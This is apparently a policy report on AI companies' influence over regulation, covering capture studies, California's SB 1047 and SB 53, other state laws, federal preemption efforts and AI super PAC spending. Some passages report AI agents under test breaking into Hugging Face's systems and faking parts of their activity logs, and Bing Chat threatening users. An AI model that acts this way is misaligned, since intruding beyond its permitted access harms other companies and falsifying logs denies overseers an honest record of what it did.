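The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. It drew 25 at random from a pool that experts had shared with one another. The other 75 came from a Google News search around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, which returned 24,629 results. The researchers kept only articles from Reuters, which they chose for its reliability, and only those with words such as "openai", "musk", "antitrust" or "summit" in the title. They narrowed the remaining 683 articles to 181 by judging the titles, then sampled 75.

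They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, mostly discourse influence and elusion of law. They judged that 49 articles also contained an argument that served to justify capture. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15) and appeals to the national interest, such as the fear of falling behind other countries.

These counts depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles that experts had shared but in only 3 percent of those from Reuters. The difference reflects what Reuters reporters were writing about, not how much companies lobbied. To estimate how often companies use a tactic, a researcher would also need to know about the occasions that went unreported, which include most private meetings.

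The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final list. Another team might agree on a different list. Some labels also assume what a critic would want proved. For example, the researchers class the complaint that rules are inconsistent as a narrative that supports capture, but the complaint is sometimes true. Breaking copyright law is also different from changing it.

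Even a complete and undisputed count would not show the effect on rules. For example, an article may accurately report that a company lobbied against a clause that legislators had already decided to drop. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results provide no evidence about cause and effect.

### Evidence in public comments

Before a US agency finalizes a rule, it generally has to publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and consider them. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering information. Each proposal or request has its own public file, called a docket.

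The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that companies can gain an advantage in this process by submitting large amounts of technical material, which she calls information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in AI policy. They identified 40 federal dockets that were closely related to AI and had led to some government response, with 13,698 comments in total. They removed 10,452 comments under two pages long, most of them from individuals, as well as unreadable files and duplicates from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. The appendix lists all of these under 26 dockets, so the other 14 apparently had none left.

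The researchers then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract each citation and the sentence it supported. They gave it separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists, and checked its output against about 100 comments they had marked up by hand. About 80 percent of what the model extracted was correct, and it found 81 to 90 percent of what the researchers had marked. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government material and websites.

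Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a regression to compare comments of equal length. The regression also adjusted for organisations that comment repeatedly and for differences between dockets. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times and government bodies a little over twice as many. For research articles alone, universities cited about eight times as many as businesses. Only individuals cited less than businesses.

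Companies' comments contained less technical evidence than other people's, though they should have contained more if companies were overwhelming regulators with it. Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work either. Of the 38 commenters who accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. For these reasons, Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone allow companies to capture regulators.

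The result for "business" excludes trade associations, which often speak for the same companies. These associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, and over three times as many legal sources. Companies may rely on them to make the arguments that cite sources. Citations are also a rough measure of information, since a company can describe its own systems in detail without citing anything. Comparing comments at equal length also leaves out any advantage companies get from writing longer comments or more of them, and businesses submitted 709 of the comments, more than any other group.

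Tran and colleagues could not test what regulators did with the evidence, because many of the dockets have not led to a rule.

### How the findings fit together

The study of comments examines a different channel of influence from the other two, so its findings do not necessarily contradict theirs. Agenda-setting and private meetings can determine what an agency proposes before any docket opens. A company that has already persuaded the officials has little need to submit a well-sourced comment, and citations may not help a company that has failed to persuade them. Businesses may therefore cite few sources whether they have a great deal of influence or very little.

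"Information overload" is the only channel that both studies cover, and their findings on it roughly agree. Wei and colleagues included it in their list, but it came up in only one interview, when an expert mentioned the many comments that industry had sent to a federal standards agency. Tran and colleagues found little sign of it in the comments they studied.

The way companies frame the debate is also prominent in both the interviews and the news study. This overlap is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Birhane and colleagues drew on the earlier paper when they reviewed the field, and because outsiders can see framing more easily than other kinds of influence.

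### When a demand for evidence delays a rule

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that calls for more proof can postpone AI rules indefinitely, because AI companies control much of the evidence. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so outside researchers could not learn from it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies had earlier called for more research to delay regulation.

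Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, since these produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models, reporting incidents and having outsiders assess risks.

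In the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise, Bommasani and colleagues asked for a high standard of proof only for "highly committal" policies, and they too favoured incident reporting. It is reasonable to want evidence before imposing a ban, because a mistaken one can do lasting damage. The examples of tobacco and fossil fuels are also selective. Those dangers were real, but people ask for more evidence in the same words about dangers that turn out to be imaginary, so we cannot tell from the request alone whether someone is stalling.

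The main remaining dispute is over the cost of process rules. Casper and colleagues consider it small, partly because the largest developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding items on the list. This is less reassuring for a smaller company that has made no such promise. Opponents also fear that paperwork will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were needed.

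Tran and colleagues see a conflict between the industry's calls for evidence-based policy and how little evidence businesses cite. But they compare whole groups of commenters and do not show that the companies calling for evidence-based policy are the ones citing little evidence.

### What a causal test would need

To prove that a company influenced a rule, a researcher has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the company had done nothing. Suppose, as an invented example, that legislators weaken 60 percent of the clauses that companies lobby against and 30 percent of the others. Lobbying may explain the gap, or companies may have picked clauses that were already unpopular or so badly drafted that legislators would have changed them anyway, or both.

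A change in companies' access to regulators that was unrelated to the merits of the rules would allow a better test. Suppose two similar agencies each weaken 30 percent of their draft clauses, and then one bans private meetings with companies. If its share falls to 20 percent while the other's stays at 30, and no other change affected only one agency, the meetings accounted for about 10 percentage points. The researcher would need a record of who met whom, the companies' positions from before each decision, and the successive drafts.

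A study of influence has to measure changes to a rule's binding text, because agencies often acknowledge comments that they go on to reject. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to that text. They also cite research by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules in other fields, which suggests that comments can matter. To show capture as well as influence, a researcher would also have to show that the changes left the public worse off, by a standard chosen beforehand.

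The experts named agenda-setting most often, but it is the hardest channel of influence to test by comparing drafts, because a rule that nobody proposes has no drafts. Bills that legislators introduced are easier to study because the amendments, the votes and many of the companies' letters are public.

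## California's AI safety bills, 2024 to 2026

The California legislature has passed two bills on catastrophic risks from AI, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. Successive drafts show which provisions were removed, but the public record only partly explains who wanted them removed.

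### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered substantial modifications of such models if the modifications cost over $10 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Critical harm also included at least $500 million of damage caused by a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

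Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. It also had to be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

The bill required developers to test, before release, whether a model could cause critical harm, and to keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It banned release if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer would make this judgement first, without needing an agency's approval, and the attorney general could challenge it in court. From 2026, an outside auditor would check each developer's compliance every year. Operators of large computing clusters would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access.

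The maximum civil penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would be $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones. These penalties applied only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They might not have deterred the hypothetical developer described earlier, which gains $200 million by skipping tests and escapes punishment half the time, because its expected penalty for a first violation would be $50 million. But the attorney general could also seek damages and an injunction, and a court could disregard a corporate structure that a company had set up to avoid liability.

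### The arguments over SB 1047

The Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). That version would have created a new state body to oversee developers, but legislators later gave the role to a nine-member board inside an existing agency, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. In August 2024 they also removed criminal penalties for perjury, restricted civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes in a letter the month before. Its chief executive then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

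Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were also in favour. Senator Scott Wiener argued that governments tend to wait for a technology to do harm before they act. After the veto, he added that the large developers had made admirable promises that nobody could enforce.

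The local news outlet San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition to the bill. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, argued that it would stifle innovation and endanger California's position as the industry's global hub. Eight California members of Congress called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical" in a letter to Newsom, according to Mission Local, another San Francisco news outlet.

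Few start-ups spend $100 million on training a model, so most would have had no duties under the bill. The complaint about innovation was stronger for the many start-ups that build on models larger companies let anyone download, because the larger companies might have stopped releasing those models for fear of liability.

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought it too strict, because it applied the same standards to a large model's most basic uses as to its use in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a state law might be justified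 if Congress did not act.

Despite his objection about size, Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, and it also applies mainly to the largest developers. It differs from the bill he vetoed mainly in what it requires of them.

### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned a report from AI experts, who in June 2025 recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Wiener based SB 53 on their report. The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the text of SB 53 archived by AGORA.

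| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| **Published framework** | Required; the attorney general may read the full version | Required; the company may redact trade secrets, and the state has no express right to read them |
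| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours, including some incidents in which nobody was hurt | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; three of the four categories require actual harm |
| **Whistleblower protection** | All employees, plus officers and contractors who work on the risks | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents |
| **Penalty ceiling** | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
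| **Liability** | The attorney general may seek damages and injunctions | No new liability for harm; existing law still applies |
| **Outside audits** | Every year from 2026 | None; the framework must describe any use of outside assessors |
| **Shutdown** | The developer must be able to shut the model down | No duty |

A company can be fined at most $1 million for failing to publish required documents, report truthfully or follow its own framework. San Francisco Public Press calculated that this comes to $20,000 a life for an event with 50 deaths, but the fine is for the violation rather than for the deaths, and victims' families could still sue for negligence. The low maximum is a weakness because it does little to make a company comply before an accident.

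### What legislators removed from SB 53

SB 53 was stronger in July 2025 than when Newsom signed it in September. In the last weeks of the session, legislators removed the requirement for outside audits, which the governor's experts had recommended, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The July draft would also have required companies to report the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, if the theft could create a safety risk. A thief who has the weights can train the model to ignore its safety restrictions. The final law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

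Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut their models down, but the final text does not mention shutdown. One late change made the law stricter by lowering the number of casualties that counts as catastrophic from 100 to 50.

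Early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or officer who reported a danger. Between 2 and 5 September, legislators limited this protection to employees with safety roles. The law protects these employees when they report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt. A later San Francisco Public Press article understates this by classing the law as offering no protection before harm occurs. California's general labour law still protects other employees who report violations. But an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law may have little protection under either statute.

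There is good evidence that companies had access to Wiener while he was revising the bill. He wrote to several of them in July asking for suggestions, and talked with TechNet, a trade association for large technology companies. His spokesman said Anthropic gave technical assistance.

The evidence that AI companies influenced the bill is strongest for its whistleblower clauses. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the damage employees could do by revealing trade secrets. The final wording gave the companies much of what Gandhi said they wanted. He also defended the compromise as a fair balance, so the companies did not simply overrule the bill's supporters.

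It is less clear who proposed the other deletions. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). Newsom had already vetoed one bill, so Wiener had reason to accept the office's requests, whether or not a company had made them first. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff declined to say who had proposed each edit. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies had sent to other committees but withheld direct communications with Wiener, citing a legal exemption.

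### How the companies' positions differed

Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. It would have preferred a federal law, but argued that AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to agree on one. OpenAI, TechNet and the chamber of commerce opposed the bill and wanted a national policy instead. Google took no public position. Meta set up a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to resist state regulation.

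Anthropic had relatively little to lose by supporting the bill. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them did so consistently. A company that already does this carefully gives up little when a law requires its competitors to do it too.

OpenAI also published safety frameworks, so the cost of writing one does not explain its opposition. In OpenAI's letter *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. The final act includes a narrower provision, which lets California's emergency office accept compliance with an equally strict federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules. OpenAI's letter may not be the reason for this provision,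 since a state can have its own reasons to avoid duplicate reports.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An official at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

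SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that leads to death or injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was reported hurt and the known damage was far below the act's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

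The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is closer to what happened, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but that exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, and such a test is not obviously designed to elicit deception of the developer. The state would also have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

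METR's findings came out after the official testified. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. This reading is defensible, but the fourth category is vague enough that another official might have decided differently.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

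SB 53 already applies to some unreleased models. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and regularly send summaries to the state. OpenAI's proposal would add a specific duty to monitor models during development and count a serious break-in as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

OpenAI said it wanted developers to catch problems early, respond quickly and share what they learned, according to the Korean news report *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?* (김, 2026). The company had also begun to argue that states should adopt core safety standards first, and that Congress could then base a national law on them. A year earlier, in a letter to Newsom, it had warned against rules that might drive start-ups out of California.

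The intrusion is the obvious explanation for the change, since it made the risk concrete and put OpenAI under public pressure. Self-interest could also explain it, because OpenAI had already disclosed its own incident and a reporting duty would make its competitors disclose theirs. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents within days, also without a legal duty. In September, OpenAI supported four other California bills, including measures on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

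### Would SB 1047 have covered the intrusion?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, because it gave the state several ways to act. The bill's text partly supports his view.

SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways. Two fit the intrusion well: a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls. Neither requires an injury. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. Mission Local reports that the company noticed irregular activity in May, so the deadline might have passed well before the public heard about the intrusion.

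OpenAI could still have disputed the duty to report. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, $500 million in damage or something comparable, and an attack on Hugging Face is less likely to cause that than an attack on a power grid. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in revealed an existing danger without increasing it. The state could have replied that agents loose on the internet with working methods of attack are more dangerous than agents confined to a test. The state's argument seems to fit the bill's purpose better, but a court would have had to decide.

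The bill's ban on dangerous models would have been less useful because it exempted use solely for training or reasonable evaluation. The duties that began before training had no such exemption, so the attorney general could have asked whether OpenAI took reasonable care to secure its tests, and sought an injunction if it had not. A civil penalty would have required proof that the violation caused harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety.

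SB 1047 would probably have given the state earlier information and more power to respond, but it is much harder to know whether it would have prevented the intrusion. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thinks mandatory audits and a duty to take precautions could have helped prevent such losses of control. An annual audit might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, but it might also have missed it or taken place at the wrong time.

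Newsom's office responded that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna still thinks the federal government is better placed to regulate AI.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than SB 53. The version legislators passed in 2025 set penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations and gave state officials access to most of what companies redacted from their safety plans. It would also have required companies to report incidents that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed.

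OpenAI and a super PAC funded partly by its president lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the act into line with SB 53. Hochul then sent legislators a draft that replaced their bill with wording taken almost entirely from the California law, according to reporting that San Francisco Public Press cites. The sponsors resisted and kept some stronger provisions. When Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with California's usual 15 days, and a new oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell to $1 million. For later violations it fell to $3 million, a tenth of what legislators had passed.

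Illinois followed with a similar law. AEI groups all three states' laws together because they rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. This similarity reduces conflict between state rules, since a developer can use much of the same material in each state. But states that copy California's model can also copy its gaps.

### Putting SB 53 into practice

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that California's early choices will shape how it manages AI risks for years. Officials must decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports need urgent attention.

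Singer and colleagues consider SB 53 a critical first step because it produces evidence that can inform later rules. They think California also needs more independent capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. A company's own framework is of limited use if nobody outside the company can tell whether it works.

Few people have the expertise for this, and they move between the organisations involved. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves. They show how hard it may be for the state to find experts without ties to the industry, but not that the report's advice is biased.

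Independent audits have begun to return to California's AI legislation. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September 2026. One new law requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to undergo independent audits of their protections for children. These audits have a narrower purpose than the annual audit of catastrophic risks in SB 1047.

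### The December 2026 proposal

On 7 December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker announced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Bonta had sued OpenAI over the intrusion the month before. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power that leading developers could use for AI that builds more capable AI. Developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The emergency office would review both limits every quarter.

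Under Becker's bill, leading developers would publish monthly reports on how much computing power they devoted to safety and how much to making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Becker said the bill would apply to the five companies moving fastest, but did not name them. He had not yet settled what the evaluations would cost.

SB 53 mostly lets developers choose their own precautions, whereas this bill would restrict the research itself. Quarterly reviews would partly address the complaint that rules fall behind the technology, but they would require expert staff at an office whose main work is emergency management. Also, if the bill limits only the share of computing power used for self-improving AI, the total amount could still grow. Under a 20 percent limit, a developer with one million chips could use 200,000 of them for this work, and 400,000 after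 doubling its chips. Officials would have to lower the percentage to hold the amount steady.

The bill resembles the legal speed limits that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has requested, so Anthropic's response to the bill's details will be a useful test of that request. Legislators introduced other measures the same day, including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The package would also require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, reviving part of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

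## The campaign for a federal override of state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois all regulate frontier AI developers, but Congress could override these laws with a single statute. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Both are called preemption. OpenAI's president and some of the AI industry's largest investors have funded election campaigns partly to win such an override. People who want stricter rules, including Anthropic's chief executive, have funded a rival network.

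### What an override would change

The effect of an override depends on what Congress puts in place of the state rules. For example, California usually gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. If Congress made 15 days a floor, or minimum standard, New York could keep its shorter deadline. If it made 15 days a ceiling, New York could not, and developers there would have 12 more days to report. A moratorium suspends state rules without creating federal ones, so developers would have no deadline.

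Companies that want an override argue that fifty sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage, Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. Some people outside the industry agree. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework could help consumers and companies, but only if it replaces state rules. He thinks earlier digital technologies showed that a patchwork of laws is costly and confusing.

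State laws for frontier developers still differ little, because New York and Illinois borrowed so much from California. Future state laws pose a greater risk to the companies. A federal limit on how strictly states can regulate AI could block proposals such as California's December 2026 bill to limit self-improving AI. It would also let the industry settle the matter in Congress instead of arguing in fifty state legislatures.

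Critics object most strongly to an override that replaces state duties with weaker ones or none. The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank, warned that a moratorium could entrench the industry's power by undermining state regulators. It wanted Congress to set strong minimum standards, including bans on the most dangerous uses of AI. Another concern is that an override would slow the response to changes in the technology, since only Congress could act, and it has yet to pass a general law on frontier AI.

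### The failed attempts of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that contained a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. Republicans were using a procedure called reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, every part of such a bill must have a real effect on the budget, but a ban on state AI laws has little. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. States would have to comply with it to get grants for expanding broadband.

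On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls this a clear rejection, but the margin overstates the opposition, since Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Hung also finds that the pressure to centralise authority in Washington continued after the vote. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass an override by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but gave up in early December.

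President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. States that kept such laws risked losing some broadband money. Their laws would stay in force unless a court blocked them, but legislators considering a new one now had to expect a lawsuit and a loss of funds. The White House later published a four-page outline of the national law it wanted.

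### From a ceiling to a floor

The proposals of 2026 would have imposed federal duties on AI developers in exchange for overriding state laws. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Every large frontier developer would have had to hire outside verifiers to assess whether its precautions reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have licensed the verifiers. State attorneys general could have seen companies' confidential filings and helped enforce the law, according to an explanation from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

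The draft left states free to apply their general laws and to regulate companion chatbots, but it could have displaced all three state frontier laws, according to *US Federal*, an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper. The draft's outside checks would have gone further than California's law, which requires none. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written", because its override was so broad. He wanted Congress to fix it rather than abandon it.

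Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, it would have overridden state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states to regulate how people deploy and use AI. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

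Meanwhile, AI agents had escaped from companies' tests, and AI safety had become a more prominent political issue. In November, Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act that sets minimum federal standards and leaves stronger state laws in place, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act also leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

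None of the three had become law by early December 2026, so the state laws remained in force, but an override could still return. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill between the November election and the new Congress in January, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). One candidate was a bill that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was reportedly negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they seemed far from a deal.

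### Leading the Future and Public First

Two networks of super PACs have tried to influence who writes these laws. Super PACs can spend without limit but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with support from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others. It campaigns against policies that it thinks would hold back innovation, help China dominate AI or make AI's benefits harder to deliver, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). It wants one national set of rules. The venture firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to filings cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman and his wife, Anna, are among the largest donors, and NOTUS, a political news outlet,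 lists Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale as another backer.

Reports of how much the network raised vary widely. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, Michigan Public put the total at more than $75 million. The lower figure fits the reported totals for the main super PAC, which raised more than $50 million in 2025 (Texas Tribune, 2026) and another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios). The higher figure also includes affiliated groups, which probably explains much of the difference.

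Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws. But its co-founder Brad Carson said an override would be natural if Congress passed a "comprehensive federal approach", according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Public First pledged to spend $50 million on candidates from both parties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge's (2026) analysis of federal election records for The Intercept.

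Anthropic gave millions of dollars to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the same network, on the condition that none of it pay for election campaigns. But if Anthropic's gift covers the nonprofit's policy work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in a single reporting period, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

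Each network has a separate group for each party. Leading the Future supports Republicans through American Mission and Democrats through Think Big, while Public First uses Defending Our Values for Republicans and Jobs and Democracy for Democrats. Voters who see these groups' advertisements would not guess from the names that the money has anything to do with AI.

It can also be hard to find out who paid. Super PACs must name their donors, but a nonprofit that gives to one usually does not have to name its own. Watchdogs call such donations "dark money", and Stan reports that watchdogs have raised concerns about them in AI spending on the midterms. Donations from newly formed companies create a similar problem, because a filing may name the company but not who supplied its money. US law forbids donating in another person's name, but an investigator would have to show that the company was only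 a front.

### New York's 12th District

The networks' most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, one of the candidates, had co-written New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator. Leading the Future supported the version the governor signed but opposed Bores, largely because he had wanted a stricter one.

Three counts of the spending give different totals.

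| Count | Against Bores | For Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge, both networks | Not given separately | Not given separately | $21.3 million |
| Stan, both networks | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | About $23 million |
| Fortune, pro-safety groups and Leading the Future | About $8 million | $19 million | $27 million |

The totals probably differ because the sources counted the money spent to help Bores differently. Stan and Fortune (2026) nearly agree on what Leading the Future spent against him. If Sledge's total includes the same $8.1 million, the remaining $13.2 million or so came from Public First, which is $1.8 million less than Stan reports. Sledge and Stan may have used filings from different dates or counted different committees as part of the network. Fortune's figure is higher because it covers several pro-safety super PACs, not just Public First. In all three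 counts, Bores's supporters in the AI debate outspent his opponents, by about $5 million on the lowest estimate and $11 million on the highest.

Bores still lost, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Leading the Future had defeated its target, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". If he votes in Congress much as Bores would have, the industry's donors will have spent $8 million without changing a vote on AI. They may still have gained if Lasher is less interested in AI, because a member who writes bills and recruits sponsors has more influence than one who only votes.

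### The general election

After the primaries, the networks spent much less. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) counted $50.7 million in the primaries but only $8.5 million in the general election by late October. It also found that just 5 percent of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which would be about $3 million of the combined $59.2 million. Campaign finance experts told The Intercept that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Voters were angry about data centres and worried about their jobs, so an industry advertisement might hurt the candidate it was meant to help.

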